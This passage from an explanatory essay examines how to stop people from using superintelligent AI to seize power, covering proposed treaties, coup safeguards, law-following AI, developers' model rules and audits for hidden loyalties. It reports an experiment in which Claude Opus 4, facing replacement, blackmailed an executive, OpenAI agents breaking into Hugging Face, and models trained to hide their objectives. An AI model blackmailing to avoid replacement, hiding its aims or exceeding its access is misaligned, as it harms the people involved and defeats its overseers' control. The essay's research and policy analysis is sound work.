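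Historians doubt that better drafting would have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered a rapid programme to build a bomb, and many American leaders were reluctant to give theirs up. But the disagreement about what should happen first could easily recur with AI. The leading country would want inspections before it shared its technology, while its rivals would want a share before they let in inspectors. Each side could put a tenth of its chips under joint control at a time, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped cooperating. They could not share a model gradually, because a country that got one complete copy would have everything.

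A joint project would also have to include China to end the race. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did little harm, since the world could manage with two satellite networks, but two superintelligence projects might still race each other. The American government currently opposes a powerful world body. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

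### A treaty that nobody will build it

One option is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so that nobody can use it to rule. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit Americans from developing or deploying it. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. An American law could not stop China, so some supporters of a pause, including Will Fithian, want the United States to stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with Beijing.

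Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty in November 2025 that shows what such a deal might require. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, perhaps a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Countries would have to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. Sixteen H100s at typical efficiency would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a small hidden cluster could not exceed it quickly.

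Better software would weaken the limit over time. At the recent rate of improvement, five years from now a run of 10^24 operations could do what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. The draft would therefore restrict some AI research as well as computing power. The research limits would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can work on new methods with ordinary computers. They would also require governments to decide which ideas scientists may pursue.

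The risk of cheating is the usual reason for rejecting a ban. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons. Under a 1987 treaty that did include inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 medium-range missiles. Inspectors could find large data centres more easily than biological laboratories, because data centres use so much electricity and depend on chips from very few factories, though they could still miss a software breakthrough.

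A ban would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who care greatly about their own survival might want it to arrive in time to extend their lives. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence could prevent all those deaths immediately, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A delay that did not make the technology safer would only cause deaths. Supporters of a ban therefore have to explain what researchers and governments would achieve in the extra time.

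The United States and China are nowhere near such a treaty. In September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The name is misleading because Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more limited aims, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries would compare ways of testing advanced models, discuss how to keep human judgment in command and set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

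Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent had said the two sides would advance the Dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet. It is unclear whether the Dialogue held a formal session there. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement also would not limit what either country builds.

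A channel for reporting incidents could still prevent one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

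## What could keep the holders of powerful AI accountable inside a country?

Whether companies, a government or an alliance builds superintelligence, a few people will be in a position to turn it against their own country. Forethought thinks safeguards could make an AI-enabled coup very unlikely if work on them starts now. But it admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power, so it matters who can remove a safeguard as well as what it prevents.

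### Safeguards and who could remove them

The proposals address the three risk factors for such a coup: AI that is openly loyal to one person, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the best systems.

| Safeguard | Risk factor | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on legitimate use | Mainly singular loyalty | The developer if they are company policy, both parties if they are in a contract, the legislature if they are law |
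| Audits for hidden loyalties | Secret loyalty | The developer, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Security that binds executives | Secret loyalty and exclusive access | The chief executive, if the security staff answer to him |
| Shared access to the best AI | Exclusive access | The developer, or a government citing national security |
| Disclosure of capabilities | Exclusive access | The developer, or a government that classifies the information |
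| Several suppliers of military AI | Secret loyalty | The defence ministry or the head of state |
| Technical staff for the legislature | All three | The majority in the legislature |

The rules would stop AI systems from helping anyone break the law, get round a company's security or give a model a hidden loyalty. They would also stop government AI from serving a political party's interests, and stop anyone from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent that, each officer might control only a few machines, or large groups might act only when several people approved. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any insurrection.

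Security measures must also constrain executives, who could demand a model without guardrails that would carry out almost any request, or have someone tamper with the next model. Forethought proposes dividing development among several teams, having more than one person review all the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal later changes. Two people could still conspire, but even imperfect security could prevent some attempts, because some leaders might consider a coup only after a model without guardrails identified seizing power as the best way to achieve their aims.

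How widely to share AI depends on what it can do. Forethought proposes giving the public access to AI that is good at political strategy, giving hacking tools first to people defending important systems, and restricting weapons research to projects that several government bodies supervise. Where public release is too dangerous, auditors, legislators from all major parties and other trusted people should have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. They would also need enough computing power, since a critic running ten copies of a model could not compete with an executive running ten million.

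Legislators need technical staff to make sense of what companies disclose. But in 1995 the US Congress chose to close its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology since the 1970s and cost about $20 million a year.

Some safeguards against coups might make a takeover by AI itself more likely. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, a commenter noted that this matters a great deal to anyone who thinks a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a human takeover by five percentage points but raises the chance of an AI takeover by one. That person would think the safeguard does more harm than good, because they would consider the five-point reduction equivalent to only a half-point reduction in the chance of an AI takeover. Audits would probably reduce both risks.

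### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders out of respect for the law or fear of prison. Neither motive would restrain an AI agent unless its designers built in something equivalent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that AI agents, at least those doing sensitive government work, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their employer.

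In one of their scenarios, a president in 2032 is losing her campaign for re-election. Through an AI adviser, she secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A human team might have refused or told a journalist. Law-following agents would have refused, even if nobody could have traced the killing to the president.

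Punishing an AI after it breaks the law often won't work. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner loses much of his sight. In the United States he could sue a human warden, but he might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI, because the relevant law applies only to persons and the state is often immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require an AI agent to pass tests before it could take such a job. They also suggest that an untested agent's official decisions could be legally void, or that AI chips could block it from running.

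The agents' priority would be to obey the core of constitutional and criminal law, and they could sometimes take actions that might turn out to be illegal. They would have legal duties but need not have legal rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which already recognises some entities that are not legal persons. She is more doubtful about the technology, because an agent might obey the law during tests and break it once supervision weakened.

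Lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to be the main obstacle to making AI obey the law. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time in a benchmark that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, and AI has improved greatly since. But an AI henchman would also need to know the law well to break it without getting caught.

### What developers' rules say about power

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with root rules first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of the business using the model, and those of the user. The rules forbid illegal activity, and OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". This covers much of what a would-be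 dictator might want, although the promises do not specifically mention coups. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes about seizing power for the August 2026 update.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to respond to attempts to seize power. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do.

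But the constitution covers only Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. For now, it also tells Claude not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgment enough. Forethought wants AI systems to alert several independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Alerting people chosen in advance might satisfy both Anthropic's rule and Forethought's proposal, provided that the plotter could not choose those people.

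These documents describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them. The best-known tests concern crime and deception rather than coups. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models from several companies played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it. The situation was artificial and the models are now old, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

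A model may also fail to recognise a coup. The early stages can look like lobbying or routine security work, and a model that handles only one request at a time may judge each one harmless. Forethought therefore wants people to review usage records over longer periods and compare them with each user's job. Later review would help little with armed robots, because one wrong response could be enough for a coup to succeed.

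### When a president and a court disagree

A rule that machines must follow the law is hardest to apply when the country's leaders disagree about what the law is. On 21 September 1993, President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament, though the constitution did not allow it. The Constitutional Court ruled against him. Parliament voted to remove him and swore in his vice-president, so for two weeks two men claimed to be president. On 3 October, parliament's supporters stormed the mayor's office and attacked a television centre. The next day, after much hesitation, the army shelled the parliament building for Yeltsin.

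If the tanks had driven themselves, the outcome would have depended on how their designers had programmed them to settle legal disputes. Tanks that obeyed the commander-in-chief would have fired, and tanks that accepted the government's own reading of the law might have too. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require government AI to reject those interpretations.

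Tanks built to follow the court's rulings, or to act on predictions of them, would not have fired. But some disputes never reach a court, and if every machine followed each new ruling, a single judge could redirect them all. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of randomly chosen judges. Forethought points out that judges whom the machines always obeyed could stage a coup themselves. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all the powers of government.

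The designers could instead let the tanks interpret the law themselves, but then a clever lawyer might find a loophole that no sensible person would accept. Telling the tanks to follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules would give those writers too much power, because nobody else could be sure what they had intended.

OpenAI tells its models to do nothing when two root principles conflict. Applied to the tanks, this rule would have protected parliament on 4 October, but it would also have helped the crowd attacking the television centre on 3 October, because the tanks would not have defended the building.

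Forethought mentions giving courts a veto over military orders. With only a veto, the Russian court could have stopped the tanks from shelling parliament but could not have sent them to arrest Yeltsin. Defending the television centre would still have required someone to approve the use of force. Suppose three officials from separate institutions share that decision. Each has a 10% chance of siding with a plotter and, in a real emergency, a 10% chance of being out of reach. If all three must approve, a plotter succeeds 0.1% of the time, but a legitimate order gets through only 73% of the time. If any two are enough, a plotter succeeds about 3% of the time and a legitimate order gets through about 97% of the time. These figures hold only if the officials are independent, which they would not be if the president had appointed all three.

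Even an AI that interpreted the law correctly might not produce the result people wanted. Many Russian democrats and Western governments supported Yeltsin against parliament because they thought it was blocking necessary reforms. Forethought's firmest advice is to test the rules beforehand on as many cases as possible, including absurd and politically awkward ones.

### The people who write the rules

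If machines follow written rules, whoever writes the rules may hold the real power. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules for its models, noted that whoever had the highest level of authority in the document could change all the other rules. Under the October 2025 version, no message to the model can override the highest-level ("root") rules, but OpenAI still writes them and could train its next model on different ones.

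OpenAI's approach is partly to limit the influence of its own opinions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality for everyone. The principles Sam Altman published in 2026 also oppose concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Publishing the rules helps outsiders notice changes and test whether a model follows them, but it doesn't give outsiders a vote, and a secretly loyal model would be following unpublished rules.

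O'Keefe and colleagues would align AI models with the law instead of a company's values. Elected legislators make the law, anyone can read it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. The company would therefore have much less room to impose its own politics.

This reply works only where the law deserves obedience. In March 1933 the German parliament, with Communist deputies in custody or in hiding and stormtroopers in the building, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws by itself. Machines that followed every later law would have served his regime well. *Law-Following AI* accepts that such machines could help an autocracy suppress dissent and lists this as an unsolved problem. Machines could be designed not to follow ordinary laws that override elections or basic rights, but somebody would have to write that rule too.

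### Searching for hidden loyalties

Good rules do not protect against a model that only pretends to follow them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover such a model's real objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Four teams who did not know about the training had three days to investigate, and three of them found the hidden objective. The fourth team could question the model but, unlike the others, could not examine its internal workings or training data, and it failed.

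Forethought would therefore give auditors the training data, the code and a record of every change to the code. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse outsiders this much access. Their own staff could do the deeper audit instead, but those staff would be working for the executive most likely to have planted a hidden loyalty.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a wider test, with 56 models that researchers each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator used various tools to search for the behaviours. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model, and some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator much.

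These experiments show that audits can find hidden aims, but the researchers knew there was something to find, and the models were less capable than those a plotter would use. An audit that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. If one developer were far ahead, only its own AI might be capable enough to examine its models, and that AI could have the same hidden loyalty.

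### Protecting a ruler or protecting institutions

Rulers' own methods of preventing coups can make a country less free. In a 1999 study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, the political scientist James Quinlivan described how rulers gave important commands to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. Saddam Hussein had a Republican Guard to protect him from the army and a Special Republican Guard as a further safeguard.

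Erica De Bruin studied the second-army strategy across more than a hundred countries in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She found that rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, because soldiers from one may fight soldiers from another. But creating a new force increases the risk of an attempt in the short term, because officers resent losing money and status. Fighting between the forces can also turn into a civil war.

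Several of Forethought's safeguards resemble these methods. Buying military AI from several companies, for example, is like keeping two armies. If all the machines still obey the president, having several suppliers protects him from a disloyal company but doesn't stop him from using the machines to seize power. A president planning to do so would have good reason to support strict audits for secret loyalties and to oppose any limit on his own orders.

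Separate forces would protect institutions only if the people who control them were also independent of one another. Legislators would need their own auditors, courts would need a veto that the machines recognised, and the president must not be able to dismiss everyone involved. These checks would make the armed forces slower and harder to command, and a president could truthfully cite this as a reason to remove the checks.

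### How the checks have worked so far

OpenAI provided an early test of whether a board can restrain an AI company's chief executive. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make anyone work for his successor. If AI had been doing the employees' work, the result would have depended on whether it obeyed the board or Altman.

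In October 2025, OpenAI became a more conventional company, but its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors. OpenAI also has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Both companies' arrangements could restrain an executive who wanted to take too many risks, but they would be much less useful against one who hid what he was doing, unless the directors had their own technical staff.

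Early in 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether a company could restrain a government. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an enemy into military systems. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

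The government's argument had some merit, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI, which could use data the government can legally buy to build a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. O'Keefe and colleagues' approach would leave the decision to Congress, but Congress had not passed a law on either question.

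Forethought considers contracts a promising safeguard partly because a government cannot change the terms alone. But the dispute showed that a government can punish a company that refuses to change them, then buy from another. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order and said its contract contained similar limits. Having several suppliers may protect against secret loyalties, but it also makes a company that refuses an order easier to replace. If a limit applied to every supplier by law, the government could not avoid it by switching suppliers.

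State laws have so far focused on other dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors every year. A law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire outside auditors. The catastrophes it covers include biological weapons and AI escaping its developer's control, but not the seizure of a government by people using AI.

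The law could still help prevent a coup, because it requires safety plans to explain how a company protects unreleased models from tampering by insiders as well as outsiders. It also protects certain employees who report violations. An engineer who discovered that a chief executive had secretly altered a model could therefore go to the state's attorney general, and would be most clearly protected if the executive had also broken the company's published plan.
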